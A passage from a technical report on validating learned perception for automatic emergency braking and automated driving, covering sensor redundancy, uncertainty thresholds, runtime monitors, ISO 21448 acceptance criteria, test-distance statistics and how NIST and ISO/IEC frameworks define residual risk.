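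Sensors that work on different physical principles should share fewer errors, but the choice of pair matters. Direct sunlight can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distance. A lidar is a worse backup for the camera in sunlight. According to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), strong light can overexpose the camera and saturate the lidar at the same time, which significantly increases safety violations. Errors can also enter between the sensors and the software that combines their data. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen images, delays and poor calibration as examples. If the camera and radar are calibrated to different forward directions, each can appear to work correctly while the combined picture is wrong.

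The team also has to decide how many sensors must agree before the system accepts an object. Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, analyse a system that requires reports from at least $k$ of $n$ sensors. It accepts a false object if $k$ sensors wrongly report it, and misses a real one if $n-k+1$ sensors fail to detect it. With two sensors, braking when either reports an object protects pedestrians but adds up the false alarms of both, while braking only when both agree reduces false alarms but misses a pedestrian if either sensor does. This approach does not work if one sensor is weak for hours at a time, like a camera at night. The paper recommends restricting the function, counteracting the weakness (with better lighting, for instance), or redoing the calculation with one sensor fewer for that share of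 the time.

### Rejecting uncertain detections

A network usually attaches a confidence to each detection, so the software can discard those below a cut-off. The team choosing the cut-off needs to know whether one that works in clear weather still works in rain. Patel and Jung (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* for networks that find cars in lidar data, using two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes.

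The detector consists of four networks that differ in their random starting values, and it reports a car only if at least three of them find it. It measures uncertainty by how much the networks disagree about the car's position and size, and by how low their average confidence is. If the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the detection does not reach the software that plans the self-driving car's path. The target is that wrong detections make up no more than 1% of the accepted ones in a frame (a single lidar scan), averaged over all frames.

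A published procedure called Learn then Test sets the threshold. It starts with the strictest candidate and tries looser ones in turn, checking each time whether the data are sufficient to show that the candidate meets the target. The last candidate before the first failure becomes the threshold. It meets the target with a probability of at least 95%, but this guarantee covers only data like those used to select it.

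Patel and Jung then apply the unchanged threshold under another condition and calculate a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections. If the whole interval is within the limit, the target is "applicable" there. If the whole interval is above it, the target is "not applicable". Otherwise the result is "not determined". They repeated this for five random divisions of the same data, and also tried looser limits, including 10%:

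| Change of condition | Not applicable at the 1% limit | Not applicable at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far | In one of five divisions, on KITTI | In at least four of five, for at least one uncertainty measure |
| Clear weather to rain | Never | In at least four of five, for at least one uncertainty measure |
| nuScenes to KITTI | In all five, for disagreement about position and size | In all five, for the same measure |

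The last row uses a different sensor, different places and a separately trained detector, so it can't show which of these made the threshold fail. Patel and Jung use it as a comparison for the other two rows. The threshold can also fail in the direction that sounds easier. On nuScenes, a move from far to near gave "not applicable" at 1% in three of five divisions.

In rain, the average share of wrong detections rose from 9% to 17%, even though the threshold had been chosen for the 10% limit. A team that checked only the AUROC, a common score for uncertainty measures, would have missed this increase. The AUROC shows how well a measure separates correct detections from wrong ones, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation, and in rain it rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. The filter was about as selective as before, but the detector produced more wrong detections, and they were distributed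 differently across the frames.

All these results treat each frame as independent evidence, but successive nuScenes frames are half a second apart and show mostly the same cars. If each continuous recording counts as one piece of evidence, the team needs at least 299 recordings per condition to choose a threshold for the 1% limit, and another 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150, of which 24 are in daylight rain, and KITTI's has 45. Counted this way, 235 of the 240 results were "not determined" or "no threshold", and the other five were all at the 10% limit. Two of the best-known public datasets are therefore too small to establish whether the thresholds carry over at the 1% limit.

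The loss of correct detections is clearer. Where a transferred threshold still met the 1% limit, it kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and sometimes almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as free of wrong ones, so a filter that rejects everything meets the limit. Each time the filter rejects a correct detection, the planning software gets no report of a real car. On nuScenes, the detector found only 40% of the labelled cars before filtering. If the filter kept 29% of those, fewer than one labelled car in eight would get through. The networks had only about half their usual training on nuScenes, so a commercial detector should do much better, but filtering out wrong detections would still mean losing correct ones.

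Patel and Jung therefore want a second target, for the share of real cars whose detections reach the planner. If the first target doesn't apply under some condition, they say the supplier can choose a separate threshold for that condition or a common one that works everywhere. The carmaker can also restrict the function or add protection elsewhere. A separate threshold for rain, for example, needs a rain signal, whose errors then count towards the risk.

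### Runtime monitors

A filter can only reject objects that the network has detected, so to catch a missed pedestrian, the car needs a monitor that detects from other signs that the network is probably failing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses three measures for such monitors, with aircraft landing as the test case. The *safety gain* is the share of dangerous images that the monitor stops, the *residual hazard* is the share that it lets through, and the *availability cost* is the share of safe situations that it rejects.

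*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a lidar detector. For each scan, the detector's internal layers produce large arrays of numbers, which the monitor summarises, for instance by their averages and maxima. A small second network uses the summaries from four successive scans to estimate whether the detector has missed any road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. The monitor takes very little computing time and leaves the detector unchanged.

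The detector had missed something in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. How many of those the monitor catches depends on how readily it raises an alarm:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among the other frames | All frames with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 28% |
| 80% | 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 64% | 68% |
| 95% | 76% | 79% |

The last column follows from the other two. At the 80% setting, fewer than a quarter of the alarms are real. At two frames a second, TRIM would raise about one false alarm every second in traffic where the detector is working well. No carmaker could let those alarms trigger the brakes. Yatbaz and colleagues present TRIM as an additional signal that takes little computation, and don't claim that it can ensure safety by itself. Using successive scans helped modestly, as the false-alarm rate at the 95% setting was 82% with a single scan.

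The alternative of raising an alarm when the detector's confidence is low did worse than chance. When the detector misses an object, there may be no detection whose confidence the monitor could check. Yatbaz and colleagues also suspect that frames with misses tend to contain more objects, at least one of which the detector finds with high confidence.

The monitor's failures are most dangerous when they occur on the same inputs as the network's. If a dark figure leaves no trace in the detector's internal features, a monitor that uses only those features cannot detect the miss. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a large general-purpose image model, which may reveal a problem when the detector's features look normal. Both models still receive the same image, so dazzling light could cause both to fail.

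A monitor's average catch rate can hide this problem, just as the network's average score can. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of ordinary misses but only 10% of those caused by dark coats at dusk. Its overall catch rate would be 86% if dark coats caused 5% of the misses, but 50% if they caused half.

### Fallback controllers

One way to respond to a monitor's alarm is to hand control to a *fallback controller*, a simpler program than the learned one. It can be slow and clumsy as long as engineers can verify it. In a driverless delivery vehicle, it might keep to the lane, slow down gently and stop.

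A fallback triggered by an alarm can't help with failures the monitor doesn't detect. If the monitor detects 80% of misses, the other 20% remain however good the fallback is. False alarms also limit which fallbacks are practical. With TRIM at the 80% setting, the fallback would be active more than half the time, and a vehicle that stopped at every alarm would hardly move. The response to an unreliable monitor therefore has to be mild enough to use that often.

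The AEB car can avoid much of this problem by running the simple controller all the time, since its rule of partial braking on radar data alone needs no monitor to switch it on. An alarm could still make a small adjustment, such as starting the radar-based partial braking 2.5 seconds before a collision instead of two, which gives the car another seven metres at 50 km/h. A false alarm would then have no effect unless the radar was also reporting an object.

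For some functions the simplest fallback is to do nothing. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, does not brake when an image doesn't resemble its training data. This safety check can prevent unnecessary braking when the network mistakes a traffic cone for a person, but it can also cause a collision by rejecting a correct detection of a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

### Hazards that the measures create

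Most of these measures trade missed objects against needless braking, or rely on a driver who may not behave as the designers expect:

| Measure | Hazard it reduces | Hazard it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the AEB off in the dark | Needless braking | The driver counts on help that doesn't come |
| Braking if either of two sensors reports an object | Missed pedestrians | The false alarms of both sensors cause needless braking |
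| Rejecting uncertain detections | Needless braking | The car doesn't brake for a real vehicle |
| Warning the driver whenever a monitor raises an alarm | Missed pedestrians | After many false alarms, the driver ignores the real one |
| Slowing down whenever a monitor raises an alarm | Missed pedestrians | The vehicle behind runs into the car |

This is why, under ISO 21448, a team that changes the design goes back to the specification and the hazard analysis instead of repeating only the test that prompted the change. A supplier who counts wrong detections before and after adding a filter will see a clear improvement, because the count leaves out detections of real cars that the filter removed. An analyst who goes through the control loop again has to ask what happens if feedback about a real car never arrives, and must now include the filter as a possible cause.

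## Measuring the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion

Once the AEB team has added its sensors, filters and limits, it has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 does this with an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion limits harm, for example to one injury from needless braking per 10 million kilometres. The validation target is something the team can test, such as a distance driven without any needless braking. A short calculation connects the two, and for needless braking it gives a practical test distance. For a driverless car, the distance is far too long to drive.

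*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) examines the wording of the SOTIF standard and finds that a team may evaluate every risk qualitatively, even though the standard's examples of acceptance criteria are quantitative. However, a team that chooses a numerical limit on harm also needs numbers for the events that lead to the harm.

### Four reasons for accepting a risk

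ISO 21448 names four rationales for a criterion and permits others:

| Rationale | The remaining risk is acceptable if | What the team needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reducing it further would take an unreasonable sacrifice | The cost and effect of each further measure |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | It adds little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group | Death rates, and how many hours a year people use the system |
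| Positive risk balance (PRB) | People suffer less harm with the system than with human drivers alone | Accident statistics, and how much harm the system prevents |
| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "globally at least as good" | The new system is, overall, at least as safe as comparable existing ones | The safety record or acceptance criteria of those systems |

Positive risk balance, GAMAB and ALARP can lead to different conclusions about the same car. Suppose a carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, and its AEB now brakes for 80% of pedestrians where the previous model braked for 90%. Compared with a car that has no AEB, the new model still prevents much more harm than it causes, so its risk balance is positive. But it is worse than the model it replaces, so it fails GAMAB unless something else has improved. Under ALARP, the conclusion depends on the price of the better camera,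 and the carmaker would struggle to argue that a camera it fitted to the previous model is impracticable.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) comes from railway engineering. Engineers traditionally take the lowest natural death rate, that of older children, as 2 in 10,000 per year, and let one technology add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000. Suppose human driving kills one occupant per 10 million occupant-hours. Someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car then has a yearly risk of 3 in 100,000. A driverless car that matched human drivers would meet a criterion of being as good as what exists, but its risk would be three times the MEM limit.

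Even a single rationale can be interpreted in different ways. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines a positive risk balance as a lower risk than that of a state-of-the-art human-driven vehicle. New cars already have automatic emergency braking, so this is a harder test than a comparison with national accident statistics, which include twenty-year-old cars. The same paper interprets GAMAB as requiring the new system to be better than the old one, whereas ISO's provisional specification of 2019 requires only that its risk not be significantly higher.

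ISO applies GAMAB to the total risk, so a carmaker may let one hazard grow if it reduces others enough to compensate. For example, an AEB that brakes more readily could save pedestrians but harm more people in cars that get hit from behind. ISO limits this averaging, giving the example of a structure that always makes the AEB brake too hard. Such events might be very rare across the fleet, but a commuter who passes the structure twice a day would experience one each time. The 2019 specification therefore rules out scenarios that are systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle, and the 2022 standard rules out known scenarios that pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A team that knows its network misses people in dark coats therefore can't justify that risk by showing that the average risk is low.

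### A limit on needless braking

In the standard's worked example, the AEB must not brake needlessly more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation. If drivers cover $M$ kilometres a year and have $N$ such collisions, the average distance between collisions is $M/N$. For a hypothetical country with 500 billion kilometres and 50,000 rear-end collisions that injure someone, this is 10 million kilometres. To be cautious, the team uses a high estimate of $M$ and a low one of $N$. It can also add a safety factor and correct for collisions in which the driver in front had good reason to brake.

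Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, since an AEB system designed to prevent rear-end collisions shouldn't cause more than it prevents. The comparison is too strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision, but it is also too lenient because AEB can't prevent every rear-end collision. A system that prevented 40% of rear-end collisions but caused as many as human drivers have now would make the roads more dangerous.

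ISO's 2019 specification deals with the first problem by simulation. Two cars travel at the same speed, and the one in front brakes without cause at up to 0.9 g. The simulation randomly varies the gap and the second driver's reaction time, and counts how often the cars collide. Engineers repeat this for each speed range and combine the results with accident statistics for roads with that speed limit. The example counts only braking that lasts longer than 0.34 seconds, and the AEB works only up to 80 km/h. ISO sensibly cautions that the target only supports the decision to release the car. If a false alarm later occurs on the road, somebody must still judge whether it calls for action, even if the fleet is within its target.

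### The zero-event test

The team now has a maximum accepted rate, $A$, and needs to know how far to drive. In the simplest test, the car passes if it covers a set distance without a single needless braking. Assume that these events are independent and occur at a constant average rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. A car whose true rate is exactly $A$ then covers a distance $\tau$ without an event with probability $e^{-A\tau}$. The team wants such a car to pass with a probability of no more than $\alpha$, the significance level:

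$$e^{-A\tau} \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \ge \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

With $A$ at one event per 10 million kilometres and $\alpha = 0.05$, the distance is 30 million kilometres. A hundred test cars driving 500 km a day would need 600 days. ISO gives the same formula but uses $\alpha$ for the confidence, which is 1 minus the significance, so copying a value of $\alpha$ from one text to another can give the wrong distance. At 63% confidence, the level in ISO's example, the distance is $1/A$, or 10 million kilometres. At 99% it is 46 million.

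The test fails many good cars. A team can allow for an event or two by planning a longer drive, and the Poisson formula then gives these figures:

| Events allowed | Distance | A car exactly at the limit passes | A car twice as good passes | A car ten times as good passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47 million km | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63 million km | 5% | 39% | 97% |

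A car with half the accepted rate fails the shortest test more than three times in four. To be fairly sure of passing, a carmaker needs a car with a rate many times lower than the criterion, or it must pay for much more test driving.

The team must choose its row before the test starts. Suppose it plans for no events, sees one, and decides to continue to 47 million kilometres. For a car exactly at the limit, this raises the probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Under the original plan the car has failed, and the team has to start a new test, usually after modifying the car.

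The 5% limits how often a bad design passes the test, which is different from the probability that a design that passed is bad. Suppose 90 of 100 designs just miss the criterion and the other ten are twice as good as it requires. On average, about 4.5 of the bad designs and 2.2 of the good ones would pass, so about two thirds of the passing designs would be bad.

This formula made driverless cars look untestable. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applied it to the death rate on American roads, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

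A year later, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gave 30 million miles for much the same comparison. This figure is lower because the paper assumed a human fatality rate about three times as high and used a distance of $1/A$, which gives only 63% confidence. For a car a thousand times safer than a human driver, it gave 30 billion miles.

Betschinske and colleagues quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a specification for automated driving. The draft suggests that Level 3 systems, in which the car drives and a human takes over on request, need about as much test driving as current driver assistance systems. That amount is affordable but far too little to demonstrate the low accident rates these systems need.

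### From harm back to behaviour

So far the team has counted every needless braking as if it injured someone. An annex to ISO 21448 splits the accepted rate of harm, $A_H$, into four factors:

$$A_H = R_{HB} \cdot P(E \mid HB) \cdot P(C \mid E) \cdot P(S \mid C)$$

$R_{HB}$ is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour, here needless braking. The other factors stand for exposure, controllability and severity. Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver can't avoid a collision in 25% of those, and 20% of the collisions injure someone. Multiplying these gives one injury per 100 needless brakings. The criterion of one injury per 10 million kilometres then allows one needless braking per 100,000 kilometres, and the zero-event distance drops from 30 million kilometres to 300,000, which the hundred test cars would cover in six days.

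Putze and colleagues identify three problems with this. The first is that the conditional probabilities may come from the wrong set of collisions. The team should calculate the share of collisions that injure someone from those that follow needless braking with a car close behind. If it uses all rear-end collisions, many of which happen at walking pace in queues, it may get 20% when the right figure is 40%. Using the right figure would double the required distance.

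The formula also assumes that only one behaviour leads to the harm. Their example is a lorry with plates of ice on its roof. An automated car might follow too closely because it hasn't noticed the ice, or it might notice the ice falling and swerve badly, and in both cases the ice can hit it. Both routes use up the same allowance. Putze and colleagues therefore add up all combinations of triggering condition $T$, hazardous behaviour $B$ and hazardous event $E$:

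$$P(\text{harm}) \le \sum_{E,B,T} P(T)\,P(B \mid T)\,P(E \mid B,T)\,P(\text{harm} \mid E,B,T)$$

The sum covers only combinations that the team has identified.

The third problem is that ISO's example treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they can depend on the system. A driverless car that is programmed to favour motorways will meet more lorries. In a car with AEB, the driver chooses the route, so exposure is probably less of a problem, but the harm still depends on how hard the car brakes. If engineers strengthen the braking to save more pedestrians, they can't keep using the old figure of one injury in 100.

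That figure is also uncertain. If it comes from 300 needless brakings, three of which injured someone, the true share could be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. Using 2.6% raises the distance from 300,000 to about 775,000 kilometres. Even then, the team can claim only 90% confidence overall, because either of its two estimates could be wrong. Betschinske and colleagues note that the decomposition does not account for this uncertainty.

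For missed pedestrians, ISO splits the chain at an earlier point, into how often the car approaches a pedestrian and how often it then fails to brake. With the limit from the MoSAFE example, one failure in 100,000 approaches, the zero-event test requires 300,000 approaches. At one approach every 100 km, this is again 30 million kilometres, but the team can collect approaches much faster in city centres. It then has to show that the city approaches resemble those its customers will have, including those on unlit country roads.

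### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving and rated each as positive, neutral or negative on four questions. They stress that the ratings are subjective.

| Approach | What the team does | Can it calculate the saving? | Is the result valid? | Is the method ready? | Does it work without knowledge of the system's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
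| Decomposing the criterion | Allows for behaviour that harms nobody | + | 0 to + | + | + |
| Decomposing the behaviour | Measures the trigger and the response separately | + | 0 to + | 0 to + | − to + |
| Redundancy | Tests each independent channel by itself | + | 0 | + | − |
| Less certainty | Accepts lower confidence or a smaller margin | + | − | + | + |
| Sequential testing | Evaluates the evidence as it arrives | + | 0 | + | + |
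| Bayesian statistics | Includes earlier knowledge | + | − to + | − to + | + |
| High-yield routes | Drives where problems are likely | − to + | − | − | 0 to + |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses | + | − to + | 0 | − to + |
| Virtual test drives | Replays recordings adapted to the new car | + | 0 | − | − |
| Scenario-based testing | Tests chosen scenarios and weights the results | 0 to + | 0 | 0 | − to + |

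The review concludes that none of the ten approaches can fully replace driving on real roads, and that none is both widely accepted and fully worked out. The supplier Continental funded the review. The two researchers who led it have published work on decomposing the behaviour and on extreme value analysis, which are among the approaches they most want others to study, though they don't rate either one especially well.

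With *sequential testing*, the team doesn't have to fix the distance in advance. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the car has one event per 10 million kilometres (too many) or one per 50 million (good), and stops when the evidence clearly favours one. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, Wald's standard version passes the car after 37 million kilometres without an event. Each event adds 20 million kilometres to the distance needed to pass, and two events in the first 3 million fail the car. If no events occur, this test requires more distance than the zero-event test, but the team doesn't have to restart the count after an event unless it changes the car. Betschinske and colleagues found that a 2024 proposal for driver assistance had reduced the test distance by comparing a barely acceptable car with a worse one. Cars that miss the criterion can pass such a test more often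 than its error rate suggests.

In *Bayesian statistics*, the team begins with a "prior", a distribution describing its beliefs about the rate before the test. If it treats all rates as equally plausible, it gets the familiar 30 million kilometres. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice for someone with no prior knowledge, the answer is 19 million. The difference comes only from the choice of prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the first prior until there is an accepted way to include earlier evidence. That seems wise for a release decision, but treating all rates as equally plausible is still an assumption, and treating all distances between events as equally plausible would give a different result.

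Earlier evidence can still be worth including. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that engineers should combine road tests with evidence from verifying simpler safety subsystems that don't rely on machine learning. The AEB car's rule for braking on radar data alone would be a good candidate. Twenty million event-free kilometres with the previous model's network would be weak evidence unless the team can show that that network and the new one make similar mistakes.

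*High-yield routes* require a correction to the event counts, because the test no longer has the same mix of conditions as everyday driving. Suppose 5% of everyday driving is at dusk but the team does half its test driving then. Each event at dusk counts as 0.1 events and each event at other times as 1.9, so one needless braking at noon outweighs ten at dusk. The correction is simple with one condition, but a real route differs from everyday driving in dozens of ways, and Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had applied it to road tests.

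*Extreme value analysis* fits a curve to near misses and extends it to estimate how often collisions occur. In published work it needed much less driving than the zero-event test and agreed with accident statistics, but the results depended strongly on how the researchers measured near misses. It works best when danger builds gradually, as when a driver follows a little too closely. A neural network, however, might ignore a shadow in one image and report it as a pedestrian in the next, with no near miss to record.

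In one of the two main forms of simulation, engineers routinely replay recorded sensor data through new software, which can avoid a new test drive if the sensors stay the same. If engineers reposition the camera or increase its resolution, the old images no longer match what it will record. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings for new sensors, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details.

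The other form, scenario-based testing, starts from a list of scenarios and an estimate of how often each occurs. Engineers simulate the car's response to each scenario and add up the expected number of dangerous events. Nobody has established what share of the possible scenarios the list must cover. Simulated sensor data is also not yet realistic enough to replace road tests, which matters especially for a learned detector because it may respond to rendering details that a human wouldn't notice.

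### A risk estimate built from parts

For BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, engineers estimated the risk from measurements of its parts. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the method. Its criterion is a positive risk balance with a safety factor $k_s$ greater than 1, which must hold separately for three levels of injury:

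$$k_s \cdot \lambda_{\text{system}} < \lambda_{\text{human}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of incidents per hour. In an illustration by Werling and colleagues, a billion hours of manual driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, so the human rate for severe or fatal injuries is $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour. With a safety factor of 2, the zero-event test would take 40 million hours, or a thousand cars driving day and night for four and a half years. They call this the "approval trap".

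To avoid it, they divide the risk among scenarios. For a short event, such as a slower car cutting in, the injury rate is

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}} = \lambda_{\text{scenario}} \cdot p_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot p_{\text{collision}} \cdot p_{\text{injury}}$$

Suppose cars cut in once every ten hours, a late reaction leads to a collision half the time, and 2% of those collisions cause a severe injury. If the team accepts at most $10^{-9}$ severe injuries per hour from this scenario, the system may react late to at most one cut-in in a million. Engineers then measure how often each component fails, combine the results in a simulation that draws the uncertain quantities at random, and check which quantities affect the total most. The team uses this to decide whether to change the design or collect more data.

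Redundancy greatly reduces the amount of test data needed. In another of their examples, three sensors each see the same 1,000 pedestrians. The first misses none, the second misses one and the third misses two. The car brakes if at least two sensors detect a pedestrian. If the sensors fail independently, the estimated probability that the car misses a pedestrian is 1.1 in 100,000. A team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters, 100 times as many, to reach a similar estimate. However, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors of the two weaker sensors would make the true probability more than twenty times as high as the estimate.

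Regulators approved a system based on this framework. But Werling and colleagues chose the numbers in these examples to explain the method and don't give BMW's real ones, so readers can judge the reasoning but not how safe the car is. The criterion depends on where the system operates. If human drivers seldom cause serious injuries in traffic jams, a system limited to traffic jams must beat a stricter benchmark than one that drives everywhere.

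### What the mathematics cannot cover

All these calculations assume that the test resembles the driving customers will do. A carmaker that tests its AEB only from April to October learns nothing about how it performs in snow. Suppose snow makes up 3% of its customers' driving, and the AEB brakes needlessly once every 1,000 km in it. Snow alone would then cause three needless braking events per 100,000 km of total driving, three times the limit in the decomposed example. The car could still pass every summer test, and more summer driving wouldn't reveal the problem. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* also points out that a developer can easily accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads.

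The 2019 specification gives an example of a planned mix, with 50% of the data from daytime, 35% from night and 15% from dusk. Planning the mix protects only against gaps that someone has thought of, and a condition missing from the plan may also be missing from the model that supplies the probabilities.

A shorter test also exposes the car to fewer rare conditions. Decomposing the criterion cut the test distance from 30 million km to 300,000 km. A condition that occurs once per million kilometres would almost certainly appear in the longer test, but has a 74% chance of never appearing in the shorter one. The shorter test may be enough to show that the average rate is acceptable, but it is much less likely to find a bridge that makes the car brake every time. A team that has cut its driving by 99% should probably use some of the time saved to look for such places.

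Betschinske and colleagues warn that older recordings may be less relevant to a new system because traffic changes. A team can add new recordings, but it can't calculate in advance how quickly the old ones will become less relevant.

A more immediate problem is that retraining invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. *Certified Control* (2021) makes this point about code changes, and it also applies to retraining because the retrained network may make new mistakes in any conditions. If a carmaker retrains every three months and the zero-event test takes 600 days, no version will be in use long enough to complete the test.

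Replaying the recordings through the new network works particularly well for finding needless braking. Everything up to the moment of braking is the same as on the original drive, so engineers only have to inspect the places where the new version would brake. Replay works less well for a driverless car, because a different decision changes what happens next. It also becomes less informative with each version, because developers use the recordings to find mistakes and correct them in the next round of training. After a few rounds, a clean result on those 30 million kilometres shows mainly that the network has learned to handle those roads, and the team needs new recordings to find out how it handles others.

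## How NIST, ISO/IEC and EU rules treat the risk that remains

A carmaker whose automatic emergency braking has passed its test drives may also have to follow rules written for AI in general. These rules focus more on who approved the remaining risk and who knows about it than on how often the car brakes unnecessarily. None of them sets a numerical limit on that risk. The main US framework, from NIST, leaves the limit to each organisation. An ISO/IEC standard requires managers to approve whatever risk remains, and EU law requires that risk to be acceptable but doesn't define "acceptable".

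### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Its use is voluntary. As NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) explains, the framework isn't tied to any sector or use, so the same text has to serve for a pedestrian detector and for a program that sorts job applications. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions:

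| Function | What it involves | For the AEB detector |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, roles and accountability, with executives responsible for decisions about risk | The board decides who may release a retrained network |
| Map | The system's purpose, setting and possible effects, leading to a first decision on whether to go ahead | The team records that people will drive the car at dusk, and that pedestrians and following drivers could get hurt |
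| Measure | Tests and monitoring, with a record of any risks that nobody can measure | Engineers count runs of missed pedestrians at each light level |
| Manage | Priorities, treatment, and plans for incidents and for switching the system off | The carmaker adds braking on radar data and documents the remaining risk |

Each function consists of numbered outcomes, and organisations may choose which to apply. A carmaker can truthfully say that it uses the framework even if it skips, for instance, the outcome on fairness and bias, which could reveal that the network misses some groups of people more often than others.

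### Two definitions of residual risk

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment. The definition comes from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary for risk management. But the outcome MANAGE 1.4, in the same framework, defines residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". An invented fleet of AEB cars shows how the two can differ:

| Risk | Injuries per year before treatment | Treatment | Injuries per year afterwards |
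|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians at dusk | 20 | Mitigated: the car also brakes on radar data | 10 |
| Needless braking | 6 | Transferred: an insurer pays the victims | 6 |
| Missed cyclists with trailers | 1 | Accepted | 1 |

The residual risk is 17 injuries a year under the first definition and 7 under a literal reading of the second, which excludes the ten remaining injuries at dusk because the carmaker has mitigated that risk. The insured injuries still count under the second definition because NIST lists transferring a risk separately from mitigating it. NIST's *Manage*, part of the framework's online playbook, gives some support to the literal reading. It advises organisations to record which risks they have accepted, transferred or mitigated only minimally, and halving the number of injuries is more than minimal mitigation.

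NIST may have meant the unmitigated part of every risk, which would bring the total back to 17. Its definition would still differ from Guide 73's in two ways. Under Guide 73, residual risk can include risks nobody has identified, such as the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448, and these can't appear in a sum of listed risks. A sum also needs a common unit. If the car saves camera recordings whenever the driver brakes hard, the carmaker also has a privacy risk, and nobody knows how to measure leaked recordings and broken legs in the same unit.

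The insured risk is awkward under either definition. Insurance doesn't prevent injuries, but it reduces what they cost the carmaker, whose finance department might well record the risk as nearly gone. ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the medical standard ISO 14971 avoid this problem by defining residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce or control it. Insurance is not such a measure, because it doesn't make an injury less likely or less severe.

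MANAGE 1.4 also mentions only the risks to "downstream acquirers" and end users, which for the AEB car means the people who buy it and drive it. *Framing Risk* says that residual risk affects other individuals and communities too, but a carmaker could comply with MANAGE 1.4 by documenting the danger that a rear-end collision poses to its customers and leaving out the danger to the pedestrian in the dark coat.

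### Tolerance, treatment and stopping

NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST expects organisations to follow laws or sector guidelines where they exist, and to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where they don't. The organisation documents its tolerance under MAP 1.5 and shows under MEASURE 2.6 that the residual risk does not exceed it. One carmaker might tolerate an injury every 100,000 km and another only one every 10 million km, and both could satisfy MAP 1.5 and MEASURE 2.6.

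The organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each high-priority risk. Under MANAGE 2.1, it also considers workable alternatives that don't use AI. For the carmaker, one alternative might be a radar-only AEB system, which would brake needlessly more often but be much easier to analyse.

The NIST framework comes closest to setting a limit in its guidance on when to stop. If a system presents an unacceptable level of risk, NIST says that development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of such risk are imminent significant impacts, severe harms that are already occurring, and catastrophic risks. Taken literally, the second example would require stopping every AEB system, because in any large fleet some pedestrians will die in collisions that the system failed to prevent. The carmaker therefore still needs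 its own tolerance to decide which severe harms justify stopping.

The phrase "in a safe manner" matters for AEB. If a carmaker discovers that its network fails to detect people at dusk and switches off the whole function in a million cars, it removes protection from everyone the network would have detected. Reverting to an earlier version, or restricting only the part that fails, would probably hurt fewer people.

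### The revision and the infrastructure profile

Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect outcomes such as the one calling for a diverse team to inform decisions about risk. The instruction gives NIST no particular reason to reconcile the two definitions of residual risk, but NIST could conveniently do so during a revision.

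NIST is also planning a version of the framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced it on 7 April 2026. The profile is meant to help operators choose risk-management practices and pass their requirements on to developers and suppliers. It will address needs that the general framework barely covers, such as deterministic behaviour and systems that degrade gracefully. One example is autonomous vehicles with several kinds of sensing, redundant safety systems and deterministic fail-safe controllers. The AEB car's rule for braking on radar data is a similar safeguard.

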